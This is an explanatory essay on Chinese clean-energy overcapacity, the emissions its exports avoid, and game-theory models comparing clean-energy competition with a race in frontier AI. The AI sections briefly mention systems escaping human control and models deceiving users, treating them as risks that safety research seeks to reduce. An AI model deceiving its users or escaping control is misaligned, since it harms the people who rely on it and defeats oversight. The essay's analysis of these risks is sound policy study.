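Panel prices fell by 35% in 2024 alone. Six of the largest Chinese solar companies lost a combined 25 billion yuan ($3.7 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese PV Firms Show Signs of Improvement* (2026). Tongwei lost the most, 6.8 billion yuan. Five of the six had debts exceeding 75% of their assets. Most of them lost less in the third quarter than in the second, which may be an early result of Beijing's campaign.

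The average price of a battery pack also fell, from $139 per kilowatt-hour in 2023 to $108 in 2025 (Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025)). BloombergNEF, the research firm behind these figures, named overcapacity as one cause, along with intense competition and a shift to cheaper battery chemistry (*Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025)). In 2026 prices rose for only the second time since the firm began tracking them in 2010. The table gives the firm's figures as reported in IT之家's *BNEF：2026年全球电池价格多年来首次上涨，行业走向成熟* (2026).

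| | Price per kilowatt-hour, 2026 | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World average | $117 | +5% |
| China | $88 | +2% |
| Europe | $130 | −4% |
| North America | $145 | +16% |
| Batteries for vehicles, worldwide | $104 | +2% |
| Batteries for grids and other fixed storage, worldwide | $89 | +23% |

Battery pack costs rose 5% in 2026 as demand for storage batteries soared and China raised taxes on batteries and cut the tax refund on exports. American tariffs and sourcing rules explain much of the rise in North America. Even so, packs cost 92% less than in 2010 after inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). A glut can therefore end quickly when demand catches up, without prices returning to their original level.

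### How much carbon the exports avoid

The main estimate of the emissions avoided by Chinese clean-tech exports comes from Myllyvirta (2026), in *China’s clean-tech exports in 2026 to avoid as much CO2*, an analysis for the website Carbon Brief. He expects the equipment China exports in 2026 to avoid about 450 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year once it is in use, which is roughly what Brazil emits from fossil fuels and nearly 2% of emissions outside China. Over its lifetime, he expects the equipment to avoid 8,400 million tonnes.

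Myllyvirta uses customs data to work out how much equipment each country bought. For solar panels and wind turbines, he then estimates:

CO2 avoided per year = capacity × yearly output per unit of capacity × emissions per unit of the power replaced

The last two terms depend on the country. A panel produces more electricity in sunny Pakistan than in Germany, and it avoids more carbon where it replaces coal power. This is why 76% of the lifetime carbon savings from exports in the first nine months of 2026 are in the global South, although richer countries bought more of the equipment by value.

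The table shows his results for 2025 exports and the lifetimes he assumed, as listed in *Chinas Cleantech-Exporte vermeiden 450 Mio. Tonnen CO2* (Jendrischik, 2026).

| Exports in 2025 | Assumed life | CO2 avoided over that life |
|---|---|---|
| Solar equipment | 20 years | 6,400 million tonnes |
| Wind turbines | 20 years | 180 million tonnes |
| Electric cars and batteries | 10 years | 170 million tonnes |
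| Electric two-wheelers | 5 years | 40 million tonnes |

Solar power accounts for 94% of the total. Electric cars, the subject of the fiercest trade disputes, contribute very little because they still run on power from the grid. *China's clean-energy exports in 2024 alone will cut overseas CO2* (Myllyvirta, 2025), an earlier edition of the analysis, assumed that a petrol car emits 230 grams of CO2 per kilometre and that an electric one uses 0.21 kilowatt-hours. The electric car therefore causes 83 grams of emissions per kilometre, nearly two-thirds less, on a grid that emits 395 grams per kilowatt-hour, the average for China's customers, but the saving falls to zero on a grid that emits about 1,100 grams.

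Making the equipment also causes emissions. In 2025 Chinese factories emitted about 170 million tonnes to make the exports, and those exports avoid about 370 million tonnes a year. The time needed to make up for the manufacturing emissions is therefore:

170 ÷ 370 ≈ 0.46 years, or about six months

The time varies widely by product. In the earlier edition, it was four months for solar panels, two years for wind turbines, and three years for electric cars and batteries.

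Some news coverage greatly exaggerated the result. Delgado's Associated Press story, *'This is a pivot point for the outlook of global energy'* (2026), ran on Fortune's website under a headline saying that the exports would avert 24% of global emissions. The 24% is savings spread over as long as 20 years, expressed as a share of a single year's emissions. In any one year, the 2026 exports avoid about 450 million of the world's roughly 35,000 million tonnes, or 1.3%. Reuters' *China clean tech exports to cut global emissions by Brazil-sized amount* (2026) used the right comparison, 2% of annual emissions outside China. The savings accumulate, however, so if China exported the same equipment every year for five years, the annual saving would reach about 6% of today's world emissions.

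Independent experts told the Associated Press that the estimate was in line with the scale of China's exports but that they could not validate the data. The results also depend on the method. The 2025 edition put the lifetime savings from exports in 2024 at 4 billion tonnes, and the 2026 edition puts them at 5 billion. Both figures cover the same exports, so the increase must come from new assumptions or data. The 2025 edition assumed that a solar panel replaces the average mix of power on the local grid, while the 2026 edition considers which power plants it is likely to displace, usually those burning fossil fuels.

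The lifetime totals are also close to the annual savings multiplied by the assumed lifetimes, so they seem to make little allowance for grids becoming cleaner. A panel installed in India in 2026 will avoid less carbon in 2040 than in 2026 if other panels supply much of the grid's power by then. And the analysis counts equipment when it leaves China, although some of it sits in warehouses for months.

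### What buyers would have done otherwise

*Guidance on Avoided Emissions* (2025), a handbook for companies, defines avoided emissions relative to the most likely situation in which nobody used the product. Myllyvirta's figures therefore use a world without that year's Chinese exports as their baseline. A world without overcapacity would be quite different, because China would still export many panels at prices that covered their cost.

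Selling below cost accounts for a much smaller share. Solar equipment exported in 2026 should avoid about 390 million tonnes of emissions a year. If manufacturers needed panel prices to rise by 20% to break even, the effect of the price war would depend on how foreign buyers reacted to such a rise. Gerarden and colleagues estimated that a price rise of this size reduced American purchases by about 23%. If foreign buyers reacted as strongly, the price war would account for about 90 million tonnes. If they reacted mainly to the total cost of a solar farm, which would rise by only about 6%, the figure might be nearer 25 million. Dave Jones, an analyst at the energy think tank Ember, did not expect the end of the tax refund to "dramatically change demand", which fits the lower estimate better.

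These figures leave out an earlier effect of the subsidies. Bigger factories and more experience have lowered the cost of making a panel, so even a break-even price is lower than it would have been if China had built fewer factories. Nobody has a good estimate of how much lower.

Other manufacturers could not have supplied most of the missing panels in the short run, because China dominates every stage of solar manufacturing. Myllyvirta finds that most Chinese exports went to new or growing markets, which let other producers maintain their own sales. Exports did not reduce installations in China either, because its factories could easily have made more panels. A reduction would have mattered because China's grid, at 580 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2024, was dirtier than the average grid of its customers.

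It is harder to know what the new power replaced. A white paper by the technology company Hexagon separates renewable power that replaces existing plants from power that serves new demand. If demand is growing, a country would have had to build new plants anyway, and in most countries new plants are cleaner on average than old ones. Suppose a solar farm produces 100 megawatt-hours. If all of it replaces power from old plants that emit 700 kilograms per megawatt-hour, the farm avoids 70 tonnes of emissions. If 60 megawatt-hours instead serve new demand that new plants would have met at 400 kilograms per megawatt-hour, it avoids 52 tonnes. Some electricity replaces nothing, because people would otherwise have gone without it.

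### Pakistan's solar boom

Pakistan is the best place to look for an effect of cheap panels, because its solar boom owed little to climate policy. The price of grid electricity had more than doubled in a few years, and the supply was still unreliable. Myllyvirta calls Pakistan the largest market for Chinese solar exports in South Asia and attributes the boom to power shortages and cheaper panels. In 2024 the country imported about 17 gigawatts of panels, equal to more than a third of its grid's generating capacity. Families, factories and farmers bought most of them with their own money.

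Much of this solar power clearly replaced fossil fuel. Sales of grid electricity fell, and Pakistan postponed deliveries of liquefied natural gas that it had agreed to buy. Jendrischik writes that Chinese panels are reducing the value of coal plants that China built in Pakistan. Pakistan has to pay the owners of many power plants whether or not the plants run, so as customers leave the grid, bills rise for those who stay. That gives more of them a reason to buy panels.

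But some of the solar power met new demand instead of replacing other power. A family that used to sit through blackouts can now run a fan or an air conditioner all afternoon. Suppose its panels make 6,000 kilowatt-hours a year, of which 4,000 replace grid power and 2,000 are electricity the family would otherwise have done without. If the grid emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the panels avoid 1.6 tonnes a year. Crediting them for all their output would give 2.4 tonnes. Similarly, a solar pump that replaces a diesel one avoids the diesel emissions, but because sunlight is free, the farmer may also pump more water, which draws down groundwater and avoids no emissions.

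The extra electricity made life better for people who had too little of it, so it would be odd to count it as a failure. But it means Myllyvirta's estimate may be too high for countries with frequent shortages. The boom also had causes besides Chinese overcapacity. Panels became cheap everywhere, but few countries adopted them as quickly as Pakistan, where grid electricity was expensive.

### The Iran war and the surge of 2026

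In 2026 the war with Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which usually carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas. Asian countries that import their fuel suffered first and most. In March China's exports of solar equipment, batteries and electric vehicles were worth 70% more than a year earlier. Fifty countries set records for imports of Chinese solar equipment, and shipments to Africa rose by 176%.

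According to Carbon Brief's briefing, the jump in solar exports had a more immediate cause than the war. Manufacturers wanted to ship their panels before the tax refund ended on 1 April. Solar exports doubled between February and March, while battery exports, which kept a refund, rose by 37% and electric vehicle exports by only 1.4%. The price of silver, which solar cells contain, had also fallen, and February is a slow month because of the Chinese New Year.

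The figures for the whole year are a better guide. Avoided emissions from Chinese exports grew by 36% in 2025, before the war, and by 26% in the first nine months of 2026. The exports of 2026 should avoid about 80 million tonnes a year more than those of 2025. If exports would otherwise have stayed level, the war caused at most that increase, about 18% of the 2026 total. It could have caused more if exports would otherwise have fallen, and solar executives expected world demand to decline in 2026, according to China Economic Review's *China's solar makers move into batteries as sales drop*. If exports would otherwise have fallen by 10%, the war and the rush to beat the tax deadline would together account for nearly 120 million tonnes.

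The war also makes it harder to tell what the panels replaced. A panel does not avoid emissions from gas that nobody could have bought. But a country short of gas may burn more coal, and a panel that replaces coal avoids more emissions than usual.

Overcapacity did matter in the crisis, because it meant Chinese factories could fill a sudden surge in orders. If they had already been running at full capacity, the extra demand would mostly have raised prices, as demand for polysilicon did in 2022.

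### Coal, competitors and innovation

China's factories run largely on coal power. That is a good reason to clean up the country's grid, but a poor argument that the panels do more harm than good, because Myllyvirta's payback calculation includes the factories' emissions. Making the exports caused only about 1.1% of China's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels in 2024. The calculation probably leaves out some emissions from overcapacity itself, such as those from making the steel and cement used to build factories that stand half idle, but these would have to be very large to cancel savings of 370 million tonnes a year.

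The damage to other producers is more serious, though it barely shows in the emissions figures. According to BloombergNEF, many Chinese battery companies that met higher barriers in the United States in 2025 turned to Europe and cut their prices there to keep up sales. Falling prices left European manufacturers such as Northvolt less time to solve problems of their own. Myllyvirta's finding that other producers could maintain their sales volumes is only partly reassuring, because a company can sell as many batteries as before and still go bankrupt if prices keep falling.

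Importing countries gain other business in return. In an earlier analysis, Myllyvirta valued China's clean-energy exports in 2024 at $177 billion, and the solar farms, cars and other products that relied on Chinese equipment at about $720 billion a year. Most of that money goes to developers, installers and car companies outside China. But an unemployed battery worker in northern Sweden cannot easily take a job installing rooftop solar panels in Spain.

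Low profits could also slow innovation. A price war can push prices down to cash costs, but any further fall has to come from better products or cheaper ways of making them. Indebted companies have less to spend on the research this requires. Some big solar manufacturers are already putting more effort into batteries, where margins are higher.

So far the evidence is mixed. *光伏三季报扫描* (2026), a survey of ten leading solar companies by the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, found that nine lost money in the first nine months of 2026. One of the nine, Aiko, returned to a small profit in the third quarter. It credited its escape from the price war to its unusually efficient cells, which have all their electrical contacts on the back. When ordinary panels earn nothing, a company has a strong reason to invent a better one, if it can still pay for the research. Solar products also kept improving after a wave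 of bankruptcies in the industry around 2012.

### How much of the capacity came from rivalry

If rivalry with the United States caused the overcapacity, supporters of that rivalry could claim part of the climate benefit. Some Chinese rhetoric is consistent with this explanation. In 2026 China's *Economic Daily* wrote that a faster energy transition would help the country "seize the high ground in the global race" to develop low-carbon industries. The timing also fits, since the investment boom peaked in 2023, just after the Inflation Reduction Act passed, when American politicians were constantly talking about beating China.

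The details point mostly to causes within China. Provinces were competing with each other, polysilicon makers were chasing record prices, and for most technologies Chinese companies sold more at home than abroad. Carbon Brief's *Clean energy drove more than a third of China’s GDP growth* (2026) found that clean energy made up 11.4% of the Chinese economy in 2025 and more than 90% of the increase in investment, which was enough reason for Beijing to support it. Dozens of companies making the same panel at a loss would also do little to help a national plan to defeat a foreign rival, which is why Beijing is now trying to reduce their number.

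Rivalry may have made China's central leaders slower to curb overcapacity, since closing factories could look like giving up a lead, but this is hard to test. It seems likely that international rivalry added to a glut that local governments and companies would have created anyway. The emissions that cheap solar panels prevent abroad are therefore weak evidence that a race between nations is beneficial.

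### What people in buying countries think

The savings also depend on other countries continuing to buy Chinese equipment, and Chinese companies need those sales. Asia Society's *Can China Turn Its Clean Energy Dominance into Green Soft Power?* predicted that price wars at home would push the companies further into foreign markets in 2026, where governments would have to weigh the benefits of cheap equipment against the risks to their own industries and security.

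In July and August 2025, the polling company GlobeScan surveyed 31,960 people in 33 markets for the London think tank Chatham House. Nearly 7 in 10 supported, at least to some degree, their government buying Chinese solar panels and wind turbines, according to Chatham House's *Almost 70% of people globally are comfortable with their government buying Chinese-made* (2025). About half were at least somewhat likely to consider buying a Chinese solar panel or electric car themselves. Support was highest in sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and Latin America and lowest in Europe and North America. Younger people were more willing to buy than older people.

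In the eight countries GlobeScan had also surveyed in 2024, support had held steady or grown. The United States was among the three with the largest increases, even though its politicians had warned for years about dependence on China. Chris Aylett, a researcher at Chatham House, thought the products had become easier to find and that China might look more stable than an unpredictable United States.

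The survey probably overstates support somewhat. One of the 33 markets was China itself, and in countries such as Nigeria and Kenya an online sample misses many poorer and rural people. The published results also don't include a question about whether people would still approve if a local factory had to close, which governments have to consider. Brazil and Turkey, both in regions where support was high, have raised import duties on electric cars to protect their car industries.

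## Why a race in clean energy can lower risk while a race in frontier AI may raise it

A Chinese company that makes cheaper solar panels may put an American factory out of business, but it also helps to slow warming in both countries. A race in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, could instead raise the risk for both. A developer that gets ahead by cutting its safety work may cause a disaster that also harms people in the rival country. Researchers worry about AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction and about systems that escape human control. They disagree about how likely such disasters are, but if haste makes them more likely, a race raises the risk whichever estimate is right.

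### A race game for AI

Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to develop AI carefully or fast. If only one goes fast, it wins a prize worth 100. Otherwise, they split the prize equally. Each country that goes fast does less testing, which adds an expected loss of 30 for both countries, for example through a 3% chance of an accident in which each loses 1,000.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
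|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets −30, B gets 70 |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 70, B gets −30 | A gets −10, B gets −10 |

If B is careful, A gets 70 by going fast and 50 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets −10 by going fast and −30 by being careful. Going fast gets A 20 more either way, and the same is true for B. So both go fast, and each gets 60 less than if both had been careful.

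As in the climate game with an industrial prize, the competitive choice always wins a country an extra half of the prize, *P*. Going fast otherwise lowers its payoff by 30, so the country gains only if *P*/2 is more than 30, or *P* is more than 60, compared with 20 in the climate game. The important difference between the games is how each choice affects the other country.

| Effect of one country's choice, leaving out the prize | Cutting emissions | Going fast on AI |
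|---|---|---|
| On the country itself | −10 | −30 |
| On the other country | +30 | −30 |
| On both together | +20 | −60 |
| Prize needed to make the choice worthwhile | More than 20 | More than 60 |

Neither country accounts for the spillover in the second row. In the climate game, countries do too little because they ignore a benefit to others, and a prize makes them do more. A prize in the AI game makes them cause more of the harm they ignore.

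A one-sided race also has opposite effects in clean energy and AI. A country that thinks it has lost the solar industry stops investing, which is bad for the climate. In AI, if going fast would raise a country's share of the prize by only a tenth, the prize would have to exceed 300 before the country would choose to go fast, so both countries are safer when the race is not close.

The game assumes that moving faster reduces safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to expect this: a race leaves less time for safety work, takes money and people away from it, and makes it harder for rivals to do safety research together. But nobody has measured the loss that the game sets at 30. If a country could move fast without adding danger, the race would affect only who got the prize.

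### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model of such a race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

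A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At an enmity of 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if it wins, which it would do with probability 1/*n* anyway. The gain and loss balance when:

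*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

Teams take fewer precautions when they have more rivals or dislike them more. If the formula gives more than 1, they choose full safety.

When every team's capability is public, the most capable team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, *e*. The second team could overtake only by being less safe than the leader by the size of the gap, which is pointless when the gap is large. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 30%, and a lead of 0.9 gives 90%.

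The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a case in which *μ* is 1, so the largest possible difference in capability matters as much as giving up all precautions.

| Probability of disaster | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
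| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised that information about teams' capabilities increased the danger. A team has more reason to take risks if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

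The percentages are not forecasts. In the model, teams cannot negotiate or make a second attempt, and a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. A team that thought a disaster was much worse than losing would take more care.

A laboratory experiment supports the claim about weak teams. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and that players also responded to their opponent's previous choice. Under the rules given in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe choice moves a player forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, and a race lasts nine rounds on average. An unsafe choice raises only the player's own risk of losing everything, so the experiment does not test how people behave when an accident would harm everyone.

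### Competing companies

More recent models are about what could slow the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during a period when AI is rapidly taking over AI research. If they race, this period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If they follow a common rule that maximises their joint profits, it lasts 69 months and the probability is 6%. The 75% is an assumption taken from another group's scenario, so the gap between the two cases is more informative than either figure alone.

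Gan attributes the gap to two causes. The companies compete for a prize, and each ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. Making the prize independent of speed would close 91% of the gap if that change came first, but only 39% if each company already took full account of the danger from its own research. The share differs because the two causes reinforce each other. In the two-country game, removing either cause would be enough to stop the race. Without a prize, neither country would go fast, and a country that counted its rival's losses as its own would go fast only for a prize of more than 120.

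Gan also finds that safety rules can lose some of their effect. When every company had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe fell only to 54%, because the companies also put more into making their models more capable.

Copying by rivals discourages investment in solar power, but it could reduce the danger from AI. In Gan's model, if companies published every finding immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace that is profitable for them as a group. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read what they published.

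*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that competition among more companies increases risk. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could replace people in most mental work. Above a certain number, companies race to build AGI even though they expect to lose, on average, from achieving it. Competition can also cause delay. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a company may hold back to learn from a rival's experiments. This kind of free riding discourages early solar production, but in AI it could prevent a premature launch.

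*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that restraint can emerge without a government. In its model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading company's AI gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high, the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last. Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, while hidden progress on AI makes it harder, because a company can build a lead before its rival notices. Secrecy therefore increases the risk in this model, whereas it reduces the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where companies make one choice and cannot respond to each other.

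### The stag hunt

In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) of the University of Hong Kong reject the idea that one country must win and the other lose. They compare AI to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both stable outcomes, because no hunter gains by being the only one to switch, but everyone does better with the stag.

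In Babic and Wong's stag hunt, the reward for cooperating is avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as overestimating a rival's threat, together with the gains from trade in AI. They argue that more than one country can enjoy the benefits of AI, since anyone can run the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released. This is a good argument about ordinary software, but it is weaker for military or commercial leadership, because only one country can be ahead even if many use the same model.

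A better argument for the stag hunt is that the danger may be large. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, assume that both countries bear a cost, *c*, once either goes fast. Going fast is then each country's best choice, whatever the other does, only if:

(½ − *x*) × (*F* − *S*) > *c*

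*F* is the value of getting AGI first, and *S* is the value of getting it second. A careful country beats a fast one with probability *x*, so a country that goes fast against a careful rival raises its chance of winning from ½ to 1 − *x*.

If the prize is 100 and a careful country has no chance against a fast one, the left side is 50. Suppose *c* is 60, so that one reckless country causes as much danger as two.

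| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets −60, B gets 40 |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 40, B gets −60 | A gets −10, B gets −10 |

Two reckless countries still get −10 each, but now a country that expects its rival to be careful does better by being careful too, which makes the game a stag hunt. Cooperation is stable but requires a lot of trust, because A should be careful only if it thinks B is at least 83% likely to be careful. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress ways for each country to check what the other is doing.

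A country can have reason not to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, even if catastrophe is unlikely. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, compares building superintelligence with a pause in which nobody builds it. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good, a country that trusts its rival to pause should pause too when the probability of catastrophe exceeds 10%.

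*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows that a country could win despite pausing. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Its formulas give the following results for two equally advanced countries that are bitter rivals and fairly sure superintelligence is possible.

| How bad a catastrophe is, relative to the value of winning | Result |
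|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 times | Stag hunt: both race or both pause |
| More than 8.9 times | Both pause |

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) objects that greater danger may not stop a race that is already under way. In the stag-hunt table, once B goes fast, A does 50 better by going fast too. If the shared loss were 600 instead of 60, A would get −550 by going fast and −600 otherwise, so the difference would still be 50. A can no longer prevent the loss, so its size doesn't affect A's choice. Tan proposes making developers liable for harm and sharing the prize with the loser.

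This objection holds only if the second developer adds no danger of its own. In the first AI game, each fast country adds 30 to the danger, and the race would stop if that figure rose above 50. Two careless developers are probably more dangerous than one, though perhaps not twice as dangerous.

### If losing would be a catastrophe

Many Americans who favour an AI race think losing to an authoritarian government could itself be a catastrophe. The AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in the philosophy teacher's essay, warns that being months behind could mean "being permanently left behind". He also thinks an AI treaty would be much harder to reach than a climate treaty, because countries would be so tempted to race ahead in secret.

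If losing lowers a country's payoff by an extra amount, *K*, and two countries that make the same choice are equally likely to win, the advantage of going fast in the first AI game grows from 20 to 20 + *K*/2. This makes the race harder to stop, but each country would still be 60 better off if both were careful than if both went fast. The fear of losing is therefore a good reason not to slow down alone, but it doesn't justify refusing an agreement that both sides can verify.

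With the same fear, the game may no longer be a stag hunt. If *K* is more than 20, a country does better by going fast even when its rival is careful, because a careful race still has a loser. Nobody loses in a complete pause, so *K* doesn't affect whether to join one that the rival is sure to keep. But a higher *K* does increase the trust required. With a *K* of 100, A would have to be 91% sure that B was pausing, up from 83%.

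A country would prefer racing to mutual caution only if it also expects speed to improve its chances. Suppose A would win 80% of the time if both went fast but only half the time if both were careful. A would then prefer the race if *K* were more than 100. Caution could lower A's chances if it gave B time to catch up, or if B could cheat on an agreement without being caught. But a country with a large lead might well keep it if both slowed down equally.

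A race in frontier AI could also threaten the freedom it is supposed to protect. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, racing to build it could provoke a war, undermine democracy in the winning country, and increase the risk of losing control of the AI. They conclude that a lack of trust is the main obstacle to cooperation.

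### If the leader uses its lead for safety

A country that is well ahead can slow down and still win. Suppose A is certain to win the prize of 100 even if it is careful and B goes fast. A would lose 30 by going fast and gain nothing, and B would have no reason to go fast either. On this reasoning, helping the more careful country stay far ahead makes everyone safer. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts this when capabilities are public.

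A small lead is less reassuring. Suppose A is slightly ahead, so it wins if both make the same choice but loses if it is careful while B goes fast. Then no pair of choices is stable. If both are careful, B gains by going fast. A then has to go fast too, which makes B's effort pointless, so B becomes careful again and A can do the same.

The country behind may keep racing after the leader has chosen to stop. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader with an 88% chance of winning an equal contest pauses if a catastrophe is at least 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The country behind keeps racing until a catastrophe is 3.6 times as bad, so only the leader pauses between those two values.

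A leader's advantage is also temporary. In an example in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Most of the follower's early progress comes from the leader's discoveries, and it learns less from them as the gap closes. A pause by both countries remains workable for about 19 months, or 25.5 months if both also do more safety research and let each other check. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated late would catch up more quickly.

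The leader must also use the time it has gained to work on safety. A government that won support by promising to beat China may find it hard to explain why it is slowing down.

### If the benefits spread

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI could bring enormous advances in biology, economic development and peace. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he also describes its arrival as a dangerous rite of passage. If a medicine discovered with AI in one country can save lives in another, faster AI development benefits other countries as well as putting them at risk.

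Suppose each country that goes fast also brings both countries benefits worth 20. The net harm falls from 30 to 10, but both countries still go fast, and each gets 30 instead of the 50 it would get if both were careful. If the benefits are worth 40, they outweigh the harm and each country gets 70 by racing, so AI resembles clean energy. The benefits outweigh the harm once they exceed 30, but only the value of getting them sooner should count, since careful development would bring most of them later. Curing a disease five years earlier could be worth a great deal, though a catastrophe might prevent the cure altogether.

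Benefits that reach the loser can also reduce the incentive to race. Suppose the winner gets 100 and the other country gets 50, perhaps because it can soon buy or copy the technology. A country that goes fast then gains 25 but loses 30, so both countries are careful. People who expect AI's benefits to spread quickly therefore have less reason to worry about coming second.

### Which parts of AI resemble clean energy

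In *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race* (2019), Pascal and Hwang asked what countries were racing towards, since machine learning is a collection of tools with many uses. Spillovers differ among these uses, as they do within clean energy.

| Activity | What more of it does to the other country |
|---|---|
| Making solar panels | Makes panels cheaper and slows warming |
| Restricting mineral exports | Causes shortages and invites retaliation |
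| Training more powerful models with less testing | Increases the risk of a shared disaster |
| Building autonomous weapons | Makes it less secure |
| Publishing safety research | Gives it methods it can use |
| Repairing flaws in widely used software | Protects its computers too |

Competition in safety research could work much like competition in solar panels. If American researchers found a reliable way to detect when a model was deceiving its users, Chinese developers could use it as well. But safety research can also speed up the race, because a company that trusts its models more may develop them faster. In Gan's model, companies race harder when safety research becomes more productive, which offsets part of the reduction in risk but not all of it. Safety research also lacks an obvious commercial reward, since customers mostly pay for what a model can do. A government that wanted companies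 to compete on safety would probably have to pay for it, as Germany paid for early solar panels.

Defensive work can help no matter which country is ahead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's military AI, without trying to win the race or slow it. Two countries that competed to secure hospitals and power grids would both become safer. The shared benefit is less certain for tools that find security flaws, because attackers can use them too.

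*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to. For example, a company may be willing to test its models for an extra three months if its competitors do the same, but not if they would use the time to overtake it.

China's mineral controls and American controls on chip exports resemble the harmful kind of race. Each can give one country leverage or slow a military rival, but it also disrupts the other's factories and gives the other government a reason to retaliate. A clean-energy race can become harmful when governments compete to deny each other materials instead of making more equipment. Chip controls are harder to judge because they could also widen the gap between the two countries in AI. In Armstrong and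 colleagues' model, a wider gap lowers the danger if the leader takes more care, but the experiment suggests the country left behind may take more risks.

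## How the rivalry frame has worked in AI policy so far

Some American technology companies began to talk of an AI race with China because they wanted the government to do less, whereas Steven Chu had described clean energy as a race with China in 2010 because he wanted it to do more. When the Senate questioned Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2018 after a privacy scandal, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

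Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing the race back to 2017, when China's cabinet published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 a US national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI also cited China when they asked for more money. The Pentagon's budget request for AI grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though it would probably have grown anyway as the technology improved.

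Critics wrote the article. It draws on a paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". The article discloses that the publication's main funder, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, also funded research groups that helped shape American policy on China.

### Arguments for building and against limits

The table lists some policies that companies and officials have linked to China, as reported mostly by Transformer. David Sacks was the White House adviser on AI in 2025.

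| Policy | Who cited China | Their position |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending on AI | Palantir, Scale AI | For |
| Faster construction of data centres | OpenAI, the Trump administration | For |
| Looser copyright limits on AI training | OpenAI | For |
| Safety tests under California's SB 1047 | A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Against |
| State AI laws | American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta | Against |
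| Limits on chip sales to China | The Biden administration, Anthropic | For |
| Limits on chip sales to China | Nvidia, David Sacks | Against |

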